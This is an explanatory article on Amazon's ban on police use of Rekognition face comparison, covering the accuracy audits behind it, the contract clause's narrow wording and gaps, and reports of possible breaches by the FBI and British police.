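# Amazon's Ban on Police Use of Rekognition Facial Recognition

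## What led Amazon to bar police from using Rekognition in 2020?

Amazon Rekognition is a cloud service that analyses images and video. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, launched it in November 2016 and still sells it. A broadcaster has used it to name guests at a royal wedding, a mapping company to read parking signs, and some police forces to identify people by their faces. On 10 June 2020 Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of its facial recognition. In May 2021 it extended the ban until further notice, and the AWS customer contract, the Service Terms, still contained it in May 2026. No law requires the ban. Amazon imposed it after two years of defending its sales to police against civil rights groups, AI researchers, and some of its shareholders and staff.

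### What the software does

Much of the dispute depended on which of Rekognition's features people meant. Label detection finds objects and scenes in a picture, such as a car or a gun, and does not identify people. Face analysis estimates attributes of a face, such as gender, age range, a beard or a smile, without identifying the person. Face comparison estimates how likely it is that faces in different images belong to the same person, which is what Amazon and most people mean by facial recognition.

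In outline, a police force using face comparison first loads its mugshots into a collection, and the software converts each face to a list of numbers. An officer then submits a new photograph, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software scores the new face against every face in the collection and returns those that score above a similarity threshold. The threshold is 80% by default, but the customer can change it.

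A made-up example shows why that choice matters. Suppose the software scores ten pairs of photographs. The five pairs that show the same person score 99.6, 99.2, 97, 91 and 84. The other five, which show two different people who look more or less alike, score 96, 88, 83, 71 and 55.

| Threshold | Same-person pairs found | Same-person pairs missed | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 0 | 3 |
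| 95% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 99% | 2 | 3 | 0 |

No threshold finds all five true pairs without a false match, because one pair of lookalikes scores higher than two of the true pairs. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more true pairs.

Whether a false match or a missed match is worse depends on what happens after the search. Patrick Grother, who runs the face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave a police example in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). After the shooting at the Capital Gazette newspaper in Annapolis, Maryland, the suspect would not give his name, so officials ran his photograph against the state's face database. Grother said the match threshold can be close to zero in such a case, since investigators have time to check a ranked list of candidates and rule out the wrong ones.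 A force with many searches and few people to check them needs a high threshold. But Nasir Memon, a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out that a higher threshold makes it easier to escape a match by slightly changing one's appearance.

### The police customers and the ACLU's test

The first US law enforcement agency known to have used Rekognition was the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, which began in late 2017. It searched roughly 350,000 mugshots and logged more than 1,000 searches in 2018. The police in Orlando, Florida, ran a pilot. The public learned of both in May 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, published documents about them. Orlando dropped the pilot in June 2018, resumed it in July and ended it permanently a year later; its police said that old equipment and low bandwidth had kept them from ever testing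 images. The FBI began a trial on surveillance video in early 2018, and that year Amazon also pitched the service to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. There may have been others, as O'Brien (2019), in *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*, wrote of only a "few publicly known clients".

*Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes a test of Rekognition that the ACLU ran in July 2018 for $12.33. The ACLU built a collection of 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs, then searched it with a public photograph of every member of the House and Senate, using the default threshold of 80%. Rekognition matched 28 members to mugshots of other people. Six of the 28 belonged to the Congressional Black Caucus, including the civil rights leader John Lewis.

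That is about one member in nineteen. The software very rarely went wrong on any single pair of faces, but comparing 535 members with 25,000 mugshots makes more than 13 million pairs, so the rate was high because the collection was large. Washington County's collection was fourteen times as large, so at the same threshold each search there had fourteen times as many chances of a false match.

Nearly 40% of the 28 false matches were of people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. A proportional share would have been five or six. The numbers are small, but the software may have confused darker faces more often, or the arrest photographs may have included a large share of people of colour, which would give those members of Congress more lookalikes. Both problems could occur together in real police use.

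Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong confidence threshold. A spokesperson told Route Fifty that 80% was acceptable for photographs of hot dogs and chairs, but that the company guided police to use at least 95%. Matt Wood, who ran AI at AWS, then recommended 99%. He added that Amazon had repeated the test against a set of faces thirty times as large and found no misidentifications. He also argued that police used the software "almost exclusively" to narrow the field for human reviewers, according to extracts from his post in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018).

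Amazon was right that a higher threshold would reduce false matches. Almost two years later, the consumer technology site Comparitech repeated the ACLU's test with 530 members of Congress and four different sets of 25,000 arrest photographs. *Amazon face recognition falsely matches 105 US and UK politicians* gives an average of 32 false matches at 80%, slightly worse than the ACLU's result, and none at 95%. Of the twelve American and British politicians whom the software misidentified at 90% or above, six were not white. A high enough threshold can always eliminate false matches, but neither Comparitech nor the ACLU measured how many true matches would be lost, and Amazon's figure of zero false matches doesn't show this either.

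Amazon's defence also had a practical weakness, because it relied on a 99% threshold that was only advice. Police set the threshold themselves, and deputies in Washington County, Amazon's best-known police customer, did not use the 99% figure. They picked from the five best-scoring faces instead. Amazon did not regard ignoring its advice as irresponsible use.

Chris Adzima, an analyst at the sheriff's office, told O'Brien that because a person makes the final decision, the computer's bias does not carry over into any action. Snow, by contrast, imagined an officer who sees a match to someone with an old concealed-weapon arrest and approaches already expecting a gun. Neither man offered data on how officers treat a match.

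### Two audits, only one of which tested Amazon

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the most influential academic study in the debate, tested how well commercial face-analysis software tells men from women. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had begun studying the subject after face software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers grouped the lower three types as lighter and the upper three as darker.

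People often cite *Gender Shades* as a test of Amazon. It was not one. In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, and these are the shares of each group that the services misclassified:

| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
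| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The overall error rates of 6.3% to 12.1% did not show this gap. Poorer photographs from the African parliaments might have explained it, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were of consistently good quality and included many lighter-skinned members. They found the same pattern there, and everyone Microsoft's system misclassified was a darker-skinned woman.

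*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) extended the audit to Amazon. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through new versions of the original three companies' systems, and through systems from Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition firm. They chose Amazon because it was promoting Rekognition to police. Amazon's system misclassified 8.66% of all faces and 31.37% of darker-skinned women, but made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. Kairos's system misclassified 22.50% of darker-skinned women. The three companies named in the first audit had since cut their error rates for this group by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Buolamwini told O'Brien that Amazon was where its competitors had been a year before.

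Amazon replied within days of the paper's publication in January 2019. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Wood objected mainly that the researchers had tested gender classification, which is a form of face analysis, while police use face comparison. He argued that the two rely on different technology and training data, so face analysis results cannot be used to judge face comparison. He also complained that the researchers had used an outdated version of Rekognition and had not disclosed a confidence threshold. He wrote that Amazon's own test on more than 12,000 photographs had found no significant difference in gender classification across six ethnic groups.

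The main objection is correct on engineering grounds. A 31% error rate in guessing the gender of darker-skinned women does not mean that police searches would misidentify 31% of them, and some press coverage did not make this distinction clear. The complaint about the version is true but minor. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition announces updates to its face detection, analysis, and recognition capabilities* (2018) is dated 21 November, three months after the audit, so the researchers had tested what customers were getting at the time. Wood gave no separate figures for each group in Amazon's own test, and he sorted people by ethnicity, which Buolamwini and Gebru had deliberately avoided because skin tone varies so widely within each ethnic group.

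The complaint about confidence thresholds has some merit. *Note to Press* (2019), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that sided with Amazon, cited IBM's repeat of the audit on its own software, which found an error rate of 3.46% rather than the researchers' 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, while the researchers had taken whichever label scored higher. Two honest tests of the same product can therefore produce very different results, though a service that is less often confident about darker-skinned women still serves them worse.

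The researchers answered the main objection on 3 April 2019. Bloomberg's *Amazon Schooled on AI Facial Tech By Turing Award Winner* (2019) reported 26 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award. They argued that "bias found in one system is cause for concern in the other", especially in police work, and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. Their argument gave reason to suspect and test Amazon's face comparison, but did not show that it was biased. Later that year, NIST reported on 189 algorithms from across the industry. In one-to-one face matching, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. These results supported the researchers' suspicion about the industry in general, but did not establish whether Rekognition was biased, since it was not in the study. AWS had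 explained in January that nobody could download the service and test it outside Amazon's cloud.

In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, her written testimony to a US House committee, Buolamwini (2019) also replied that face analysis is itself relevant to policing. She cited a report that IBM had given New York's police tools to search video for people by hair colour, skin tone and facial hair. Such software can single people out for a stop without identifying them. She urged lawmakers not to limit their rules to facial recognition, and asked Congress for a moratorium on police adoption until it had set up proper regulation.

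### Two years of pressure, then two weeks

People began asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police almost as soon as the sales became public. In June 2018, employees wrote to Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, asking him to end sales to law enforcement, especially ICE. By the end of July, according to Snow, nearly 70 civil rights groups, more than 400 academics, a group of shareholders and over 150,000 members of the public had made similar demands. In November, management told staff that the sales would continue. A few weeks later, eight Democratic members of Congress wrote that Amazon had failed to answer their questions about the product's accuracy and its effect on communities of colour.

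Amazon tried to keep two shareholder proposals about Rekognition off the ballot, arguing that the issue was insignificant for the company, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, rejected its request. In May 2019, the proposal to stop sales to government agencies won 2.4% of the vote, and a milder one, for a study of Rekognition's effect on civil rights, won 27.5%. That same month, San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition. In August, the ACLU repeated its test on California's state legislature, and Rekognition wrongly matched 26 of 120 lawmakers to mugshots. Amazon again said that the ACLU was misusing the software by ignoring its advice to use a 99% confidence threshold.

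Amazon said that it would welcome legislation, and Wood thought it reasonable for government to specify the confidence levels that police must meet, but the company did not agree to stop selling Rekognition to police. AWS stressed in January 2019 that in more than two years it had received no reports of police misusing the software. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no misuse occurred, because US police departments did not publish how their face recognition systems performed in practice, as Buolamwini told Congress, and people whom the software wrongly identified might never find out.

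On 25 May 2020, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, by kneeling on his neck during an arrest. Within days, protests against police violence and racism spread across the United States. Amazon announced its moratorium on 10 June, two days after IBM said it was leaving the facial recognition business.

The claim that the George Floyd protests caused Amazon's decision is an inference, although many accounts state it as fact. In its short announcement, Amazon spoke of giving Congress time to write rules. It did not mention Floyd or the protests, or explain why it had acted that week and not a year earlier. The inference is still a good one, because the protests were the large new development. The evidence about accuracy had hardly changed since 2019, and neither the audits nor the shareholder vote had changed Amazon's position on police sales. It is harder to say how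 the protests influenced Amazon. The company may have responded to the protesters themselves, its own staff, IBM's exit from facial recognition or the police reform bills then before Congress, and the protests lay behind most of these. Amazon also had little revenue to lose from its best-known police customer, the Washington County sheriff, who was paying about $7 a month by 2019.

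## What exactly does the ban cover, and what does it leave out?

The ban in Amazon's contract is much narrower than the one it announced in June 2020. Clause 50.9.1 of the Service Terms, in the version AWS (2026) published on 11 May, bars police departments from using face comparison in criminal investigations, except in missing-person cases. A city detective may not match a robbery suspect's face against mugshots, but may search video for a gun or look for a missing child. The wording leaves unclear whether an FBI agent may match a suspect, and Amazon has not clarified this.

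### From a blog post to a contract clause

Amazon's two-paragraph announcement of 10 June 2020, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, barred police from using the company's "facial recognition technology" for one year. It defined neither "police" nor "facial recognition technology". Amazon would still let "organizations like" Thorn (a nonprofit that builds software against child sexual abuse), the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children (a charity), and Marinus Analytics (a company whose software helps investigators find trafficking victims) use Rekognition to rescue trafficking victims and find missing children. Amazon said it hoped the year would give Congress time to write rules.

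Six days later, Jimmy Gomez, a member of Congress who had been questioning Amazon about Rekognition for almost two years, wrote to Jeff Bezos. Gomez (2020) asked whether Amazon would stop selling the service to police, whether the ban applied to existing contracts, and whether it covered federal agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security and ICE. Computer Weekly, a British trade magazine, also found it unclear whether police forces that already had the software would lose it. Amazon would not comment beyond its post (Thorbecke, 2020), and it did not say in 2020 whether the ban included federal agencies.

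Amazon added the ban to its Service Terms about two weeks after announcing it. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that the moratorium is missing from an archived copy of the terms dated 24 June 2020 but appears in copies from 26 June onwards, already limited to criminal investigations.

As far as the archived copies show, the ban in Amazon's contract was narrow from the start, rather than broad and later loosened. When Computer Weekly asked about the FBI in 2024, an Amazon spokesperson said it was "false" to suggest that the company had relaxed the moratorium. That was correct under the contract, whose terms the spokesperson used to describe the June 2020 decision. But anyone who had read only the announcement would have expected a wider ban.

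On 18 May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice. It did not give Reuters (Dastin, 2021) or AP a reason. The obvious explanation is that Congress had not passed the rules Amazon had hoped for, but Amazon did not say so. The clause had the same wording in May 2026 as in the Service Terms of 8 August 2025 (AWS, 2025). It sets no end date and no condition for ending the ban, such as a new federal law, so Amazon can lift the ban whenever it chooses.

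### The clause, phrase by phrase

The moratorium applies to "use of Amazon Rekognition's face comparison feature by police departments". Clause 50.8, just above it, describes the feature broadly enough to cover searching a mugshot collection as well as comparing two photographs.

The ban does not cover label detection or face analysis. These are separate functions, and Computer Weekly explained that a customer who can search for objects needs a different permission to get information about faces. Because face analysis is not banned, police may still use Rekognition to estimate the gender or age of people on video, which is much the kind of use that Buolamwini had warned Congress about. The announcement probably left out face analysis too, since people do not usually call it facial recognition, so the clause and the announcement cover much the same features.

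The moratorium covers "police departments", a phrase the Service Terms do not define. Clause 50.8 does, however, define "Law Enforcement Agency", as a government entity whose main purpose is "criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution". Lawyers usually presume that different terms in a contract mean different things. On that reading, police departments are a smaller group within law enforcement, and the moratorium leaves out agencies such as the FBI.

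The drafting may not be careful enough to support that conclusion. Taken literally, "police departments" would leave out sheriffs' offices, including Washington County's, which would be strange for a ban on police use. The definition of a Law Enforcement Agency is also too narrow if taken literally, because few agencies in the United States investigate crimes, arrest people and prosecute them. Police generally do the first two, and separate offices prosecute. AWS presumably meant both terms more loosely than it wrote them.

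The clause has no geographical limit. Amazon (2023) called the ban a "global moratorium" in a statement to a human rights organisation, so it also applies to police outside the United States, even though Amazon had presented it as a way of giving the US Congress time.

The biggest difference from the announcement is that the clause bars police use only "in connection with criminal investigations". That wording is broad enough to include a match that detectives treat as a lead and never show to a court. But police might also compare faces for other reasons, such as checking that a permit applicant matches the photograph on file or controlling who enters a police building. The clause does not cover these uses, which the announcement barred. In a shareholder proposal for 2023, the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2023) complained that Amazon had not clarified how police still used Rekognition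 outside criminal investigations.

The exception also changed between the announcement and the clause. In the announcement, Amazon said that certain organisations could continue, which might have suggested that charities could still search for missing children but police could not. The clause instead allows anyone, including a police department, to use face comparison "to help identify or locate missing persons", whether adults or children. Thorn and the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children do not need this exception because neither is a police department. S.T.O.P. (2020), a New York privacy group, concluded on the day of the announcement that Amazon would still allow some law enforcement uses, including searches by Thorn.

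The exception is narrower than the announcement in one respect, because it does not mention trafficking victims. Many victims are missing persons, but an adult nobody has reported missing may not be. Amazon may not have made this distinction in practice, since it told Dastin in 2021 that customers looking for trafficking victims had kept their access.

Kidnappings raise a different problem, because the clause does not settle whether police may search for the kidnapper's face to find the victim. A detective who compares a missing child's photograph with faces on surveillance video is plainly within the exception. But the detective may have only a picture of the man who took the child, and search for his face in a mugshot collection. That search arguably helps to "locate" a missing person, since finding the man may be the fastest way to find the child. It is also the ordinary identification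 of a suspect, which the moratorium exists to prevent.

### Why does the contract regulate a use that it bans?

Clause 50.8 sets four conditions for Law Enforcement Agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations:

- **Human decision:** If acting on an identification could affect someone's civil liberties, a trained person must examine the evidence independently and decide whether to act.
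- **Training:** Agencies must train the staff who make such decisions, including in how to operate the system and interpret its results.
- **Surveillance:** An agency may not use Rekognition for sustained surveillance of a particular person without an independent review, such as a court order, except in an emergency that threatens death or serious harm.
- **Disclosure:** Agencies must publish an account of how they use facial recognition and of the safeguards they have in place.

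These conditions go further than the advice Amazon gave police in 2018, but they leave much to the agencies. An agency can meet the surveillance condition with a court order, a warrant, or some "other authorization" that follows an independent review, which AWS does not describe further. The agency also decides what to include in the public disclosure, at its "reasonable discretion". No condition sets a minimum similarity threshold, so an agency that meets all four can still search at the default of 80% instead of the 99% Amazon recommends.

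Clause 50.8 on its own suggests that Amazon allowed police to use face comparison. The order in which Amazon wrote the two clauses explains most of the contradiction. Amazon gave its account in *Form DEF 14A* (2022), a proxy statement, which is the document a company sends to shareholders before a vote. It filed the statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 14 April 2022, ahead of its annual meeting in May. In it, Amazon's board recommended voting against a proposal about the misuse of Rekognition and of Ring, its home security business. The board said that AWS reviewed its terms for law enforcement in "early 2020", before the moratorium, and consulted police customers and civil society groups.

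Amazon gave this account two years later, when it was trying to win a vote. The account is still plausible, because a company is unlikely to consult its customers about detailed rules for something it is about to forbid. If it is right, Amazon had decided early in 2020 to keep police as customers under stricter terms, and then added a temporary ban in June. It had no reason to delete the stricter terms if police were to return a year later.

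That explains the contract of June 2020, but the conditions were still there six years later, and Amazon had not forgotten them. Nearly two years into the moratorium, it presented them to shareholders as rules in force, and it listed "the moratorium on police use and legal terms for law enforcement use" as separate measures. Between August 2025 and May 2026, AWS also edited the disclosure condition. The older text refers agencies to FBI "statements and privacy assessments" as models, and the newer text refers them to a single FBI statement. Neither version shows that the FBI uses Rekognition's face comparison. The edit is trivial, but it shows that AWS was still maintaining the clause.

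The conditions can also apply while the ban is in force. A police department that uses face comparison to find a kidnapped child falls under the missing-persons exception but is also investigating a crime, so it must meet all four conditions. If the ban doesn't cover federal agencies, the conditions are the main rules AWS sets for them.

But clause 50.8, like the moratorium, applies only to criminal investigations. A police department that compares faces for any other purpose is therefore subject to neither the ban nor the clause's conditions, so it need not train its staff or tell the public. Only AWS's general rules apply, such as its prohibition on illegal use.

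### The wording applied to cases

The table applies the announcement and the contract to eight cases. "Covered" means the text bars the use. The last column shows whether the agency would have to meet the conditions in clause 50.8.

| Case | Announcement of June 2020 | Moratorium in clause 50.9.1 | Conditions in clause 50.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city detective matches a robbery suspect's face | Covered | Covered | Irrelevant while the ban lasts |
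| The detective uses face comparison to look for a missing child | Unclear | Not covered | Only in a criminal investigation |
| The detective searches video for a gun | Not covered | Not covered | No |
| City police check a permit applicant's face against a photograph on file | Covered | Not covered | No |
| An FBI agent matches a suspect's face | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| An immigration officer matches the face of someone to deport | Unclear | Not covered | No |
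| A military matches faces to gather intelligence | Not covered | Not covered | No |
| City police match a suspect's face with another company's product, built on Rekognition | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The FBI case matters most because it involves the kind of use that led to the ban, matching a suspect's face in a criminal investigation. Few people would call the FBI a police department, and the separate definition of Law Enforcement Agency also suggests that the moratorium leaves it out. Amazon has avoided saying so. After the Justice Department disclosed that an FBI project involved Rekognition, Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered federal agencies, whether the company had restricted the FBI's access to the face functions, and whether local police could reach those functions through the FBI. Amazon replied that nothing in the disclosure showed the FBI "violating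 the moratorium in any way".

The reply might suggest that the moratorium covers the FBI, since an agency it doesn't cover cannot violate it. But the reply is true whether or not the FBI is covered, so it could equally be a press officer's way of not answering. In a 2024 shareholder proposal, the investor coalition ICCR (2024) still called it unclear whether the ban included government agencies other than police departments.

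Amazon did not say whether its ban applied to federal agencies. This omission is awkward given its stated reason for the ban, which was that Congress seemed ready to regulate facial recognition. The police reform bill that Democrats were proposing at the time would have restricted federal officers in particular, as Michigan Public (2020) reported, and would have barred the use of the software with police body cameras.

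Immigration enforcement is clearer, because deportation in the United States is mainly a civil process. An officer who matches a face to find someone to deport is not normally conducting a criminal investigation, so the ban would not normally apply even if ICE counts as a police department. Some ICE agents investigate crimes such as smuggling, and they are in the same position as the FBI.

The moratorium does not forbid a military from using Rekognition to gather intelligence, because a military is not a police department and gathering intelligence is not a criminal investigation. *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition* (Saunders, 2026) cites a November 2026 Guardian report that the Israeli military had run 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians through Rekognition. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian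 photos to Amazon Rekognition* dates the upload to early 2024 and notes that the leaked documents do not show whether Rekognition determined any particular arrest. Such use might be wrong for other reasons, but it falls outside the moratorium. It is less clear whether the moratorium would cover military police who used face comparison to investigate a theft on a base.

The last case depends on whose "use" counts. Suppose a software company uses Rekognition to build a mugshot search tool and sells it to police. The detective who runs a search is using face comparison in the ordinary sense, but the company is the AWS customer that accepted the Service Terms. Elsewhere, those terms say customers may not mine cryptocurrency on AWS machines and also "will not facilitate or allow End Users" to do so, but the moratorium has no such wording about end users.

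Biometric Update's *Amazon pauses sale of facial biometrics to police while advocates push Microsoft* interpreted the announcement as covering only Amazon's direct sales, and noted that Marinus Analytics supplies tools to law enforcement. Because Amazon named Marinus as a company that could keep using Rekognition, it evidently accepted some police use through other companies' products. But Amazon described Marinus's work as rescuing trafficking victims, so the example does not show that a company could sell police a Rekognition-based tool for identifying robbery suspects.

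## Has Amazon kept to the ban?

No public evidence confirms that a police department has used Rekognition to match a suspect's face since Amazon wrote the ban into its contract in June 2020. But Amazon has published so little about its police customers that outsiders might not know if one had.

A police department breaches the written ban if it uses face comparison in a criminal investigation, except to find a missing person. Using it for other police work, such as checking visitors at the station door, would break only the broader promise in the announcement.

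The clause applies to customers, so a detective who uses Rekognition to match a suspect's face puts the police department in breach, even if Amazon doesn't know about it. Amazon itself breaks its promise if it knowingly supplies face comparison for that purpose, or learns of such use and lets it continue.

### What police customers did after June 2020

Within two days of Amazon's announcement, the Washington County sheriff's office confirmed that it would suspend its use of the company's facial recognition, according to Michigan Public's *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology* (2020). Courthouse News reported that the suspension was indefinite. The ban was not yet in the Service Terms, so the sheriff evidently acted on the announcement, and his decision provides little evidence of how Amazon enforces the clause.

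Orlando had already ended its pilot in 2019. Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology, had searched public records and found no other US agencies using or testing Rekognition. She told reporters that Amazon was "not a major player" in American face recognition. If she was right, the ban was fairly easy to keep because Amazon had few police customers to turn away. But her count is a minimum, because public records show only some customers. Amazon did not give a figure, and according to PBS's *Amazon bans police use of face recognition technology for a year*, it did not respond to questions about the announcement.

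Biometric Update's *Amazon firm* pointed out in 2025 that Amazon had also not publicly promised to deactivate accounts that police already held. Amazon did not need to close them, because the ban still let police use Rekognition's other features. It could have blocked face comparison on those accounts but has not said whether it did.

### Project Tyr

The best-documented case since the ban involves the FBI. In January 2024, FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported a new entry in the Justice Department's yearly inventory of how it uses AI, "Amazon Rekognition – AWS – Project Tyr". The project was in its "initiation" phase, and the FBI was customising Rekognition to search "lawfully acquired images and videos" for nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information".

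Finding nudity, weapons or explosives does not require face comparison, so neither the written ban nor the announcement prohibits it. It is unclear whether "other identifying information" means faces or things like tattoos and number plates. According to the entry, the FBI still had to work out with AWS where the training data would come from. This is weak evidence against faces, because customers need training data to teach Rekognition to recognise new kinds of object, not to compare faces. However, the FBI could run both functions on the same pictures.

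A day after FedScoop published its story, Amazon replied that Rekognition had many features unrelated to faces and that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation of the moratorium. That is a fair description of the disclosure, which was a public summary from the Justice Department, but Amazon did not say what the FBI was doing with the software. A statement that the FBI did not use face comparison would have settled the matter. Cloud companies are often reluctant to discuss a customer's work, which may be why Amazon did not make one.

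Computer Weekly also questioned Amazon but learned nothing more, and the FBI declined to comment to either publication. The Justice Department did not tell FedScoop whether the FBI had limited its use of Rekognition, why it wanted to detect nudity, or how much access to facial recognition the project gave it. Nor did the department explain what happened to the FBI's 2018 trial of Rekognition's face matching. A document in the FBI's online records library appears to show that the bureau objected to some press coverage of the trial, but the FBI redacted much of the document.

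Nobody has shown that the FBI used Rekognition to match suspects' faces. Caitlin Seeley George of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that distrusts Amazon's promises, said she had not seen specific examples of the FBI using Rekognition in recent years. If the FBI did match suspects' faces, whether it breached the written ban would depend on whether it is a "police department", which Amazon has never clarified. Many people would see a breach of Amazon's announcement. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, told FedScoop that providing Rekognition to the Justice Department would raise serious questions about whether Amazon had broken its promise "and engaged in deception". He described the promise as one not to supply "law enforcement", a wider term than "police", the word used in the announcement.

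### Faces in the 2025 inventory

The Justice Department's 2025 inventory, published in January 2026, listed 50 AI uses at the FBI, up from 19, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows*. Three entries were clearly labelled as facial recognition. FedScoop also counted about five new projects that generate investigative leads from suggested facial matches and other data, four of them already in operation.

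So the FBI does match faces in investigations, but the inventory does not show whose software it uses. The department labels a use "high-impact" if it could significantly affect people's rights or safety. It named the vendor for only one of the FBI's deployed high-impact uses, so the others may or may not use Rekognition. FedScoop's reports on the 2025 list mention Rekognition at the FBI only as an entry from the 2023 inventory, so it is unclear whether Project Tyr ended, continued or became part of something else.

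The deployment dates in the inventory do not help much either. All three entries labelled as facial recognition are dated 2025, although the FBI had reportedly used the technology for years.

The clearest evidence of a plan to use Rekognition on faces comes from the US Marshals Service, the federal agency that hunts fugitives and holds federal prisoners awaiting trial. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* describes a plan to use the software on Capture, the service's system for prisoner records. To avoid giving one person two federal ID numbers, Rekognition would index the faces already in Capture, compare each new arrival with them, and flag anyone who might already have a record. The Justice Department's AI inventory listed the project as "pre-deployment", meaning the service was still developing or acquiring it.

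This is face comparison, and it works the same way as a search of a mugshot collection. FedScoop reported that it was unclear whether the project would violate the moratorium, and AWS did not comment. The project probably would not violate the contract's wording, because checking for duplicate records when a prisoner arrives is administration rather than criminal investigation, even if the Marshals Service counts as a police department. The ban Amazon announced does not depend on purpose, so the project would break Amazon's promise if "police" includes the Marshals.

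But the same search could also serve an investigation. A match might reveal that a prisoner has given a false name and is wanted for another crime, and an investigator could use a collection of prisoners' faces to identify a suspect from a photograph. If the Marshals used it for that, their best remaining defence under the contract would be that they are not a police department. They have less reason to do so than an agency with no other tool, because they already get investigative leads from Clearview AI, a face search service built on billions of images from the internet.

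### The allegations about British police

The most direct accusation that Amazon broke the ban comes from Charles Forrest, a former senior account manager at AWS in Britain. AWS dismissed him in 2023 for what it called gross misconduct, and he brought claims against it in an employment tribunal. His main allegation about Rekognition was that AWS had breached sanctions by selling it to Russia through a company called VisionLabs. He also alleged that AWS had let British police use Rekognition to catch suspects after June 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition used in Russia despite sanctions, says former employee*.

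In 2024 the same trade publication obtained documents from his case. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* quotes them as saying that the Police National Database, which British forces share, had run Amazon's facial recognition "against its entire dataset of millions of UK Police mugshots". The documents also mention police body cameras and a young offenders institution.

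If police searched those mugshots for suspects after June 2020, they breached both the announcement and the written ban, which Amazon has called global. But the passage Biometric Update quoted gives no date and does not show whether police used the system in real investigations or only tested it.

Biometric Update stressed that nobody had verified the documents, and it repeated the warning in February 2025. It also found some of the documents' points too broad, because they seemed to be based on the assumption that AWS customers must be using Rekognition. AWS sells many other services, and a police body could store mugshots on Amazon's servers without using Amazon's software to match them.

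The February 2025 article also said that British police had kept using Rekognition after the ban, "according to reporting by the Financial Times". It is safer to treat this as a repeat of Forrest's allegation than as independent confirmation, because Biometric Update's earlier account of the Financial Times story attributed the claim to Forrest. Engadget's *Whistleblower claims Amazon violated UK sanctions by selling facial recognition tech* did the same.

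Amazon first gave a muddled response, stressing that its moratorium on police use was not a legal obligation. Biometric Update took this as a possible hint that breaking the moratorium would matter less. A spokesperson then denied outright that Amazon had breached it.

The rulings do not settle which side is right about the police. In *Mr C Forrest v Amazon Web Services EMEASARL UK Branch Others*, an Employment Tribunal ruling dated 16 July 2024, Forrest asked the tribunal to throw out AWS's defence, accusing its side of forging documents about his dismissal. AWS and the other respondents asked it to drop four people and one allegation from the case. Employment Judge Brown refused both requests, found insufficient evidence of forgery at that stage, and left the disputed facts to a final hearing.

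The judgment contains nothing about Rekognition or police use of it. The judge said Forrest's written arguments were sometimes hard to follow, partly because he relied on extracts that obscured the context of the original documents. Those documents concerned his dismissal, but the remark is also a reason to want the full text behind his claim about the mugshots.

Forrest won an appeal on 10 June 2025 in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Mr Charlie Forrest v Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL UK Branch* (2025). A tribunal had struck out claims he had brought because he missed a deadline for completing a draft list of the issues in dispute. According to *EAT sets key precedents on striking out for non-compliance*, published by Cloisters, the chambers of the barrister who represented him, the appeal judge held that the tribunal should first have considered whether a fair trial was still possible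 and tried an "unless order", a final warning that a claim will fail unless the person complies. Hobbs (2025) gives the same account in *The Tribunal should deploy Unless Orders before moving to Strike Out*, a summary from another chambers. The appeal was about procedure, so Forrest's success is not evidence for his allegations about Rekognition.

These may not be the last rulings. The Employment Tribunal's official page for the 2023 claims, *Mr C Forrest v Amazon Web Services Emeasarl UK Branch and others*, also lists a reserved judgment, which a judge gives in writing after a hearing. But even if Forrest ultimately wins, that would not necessarily establish what the police did. British law can protect whistleblowers who reasonably believed what they reported, even if they were mistaken, and he could also win on other grounds, such as disability discrimination.

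### How far can outsiders check?

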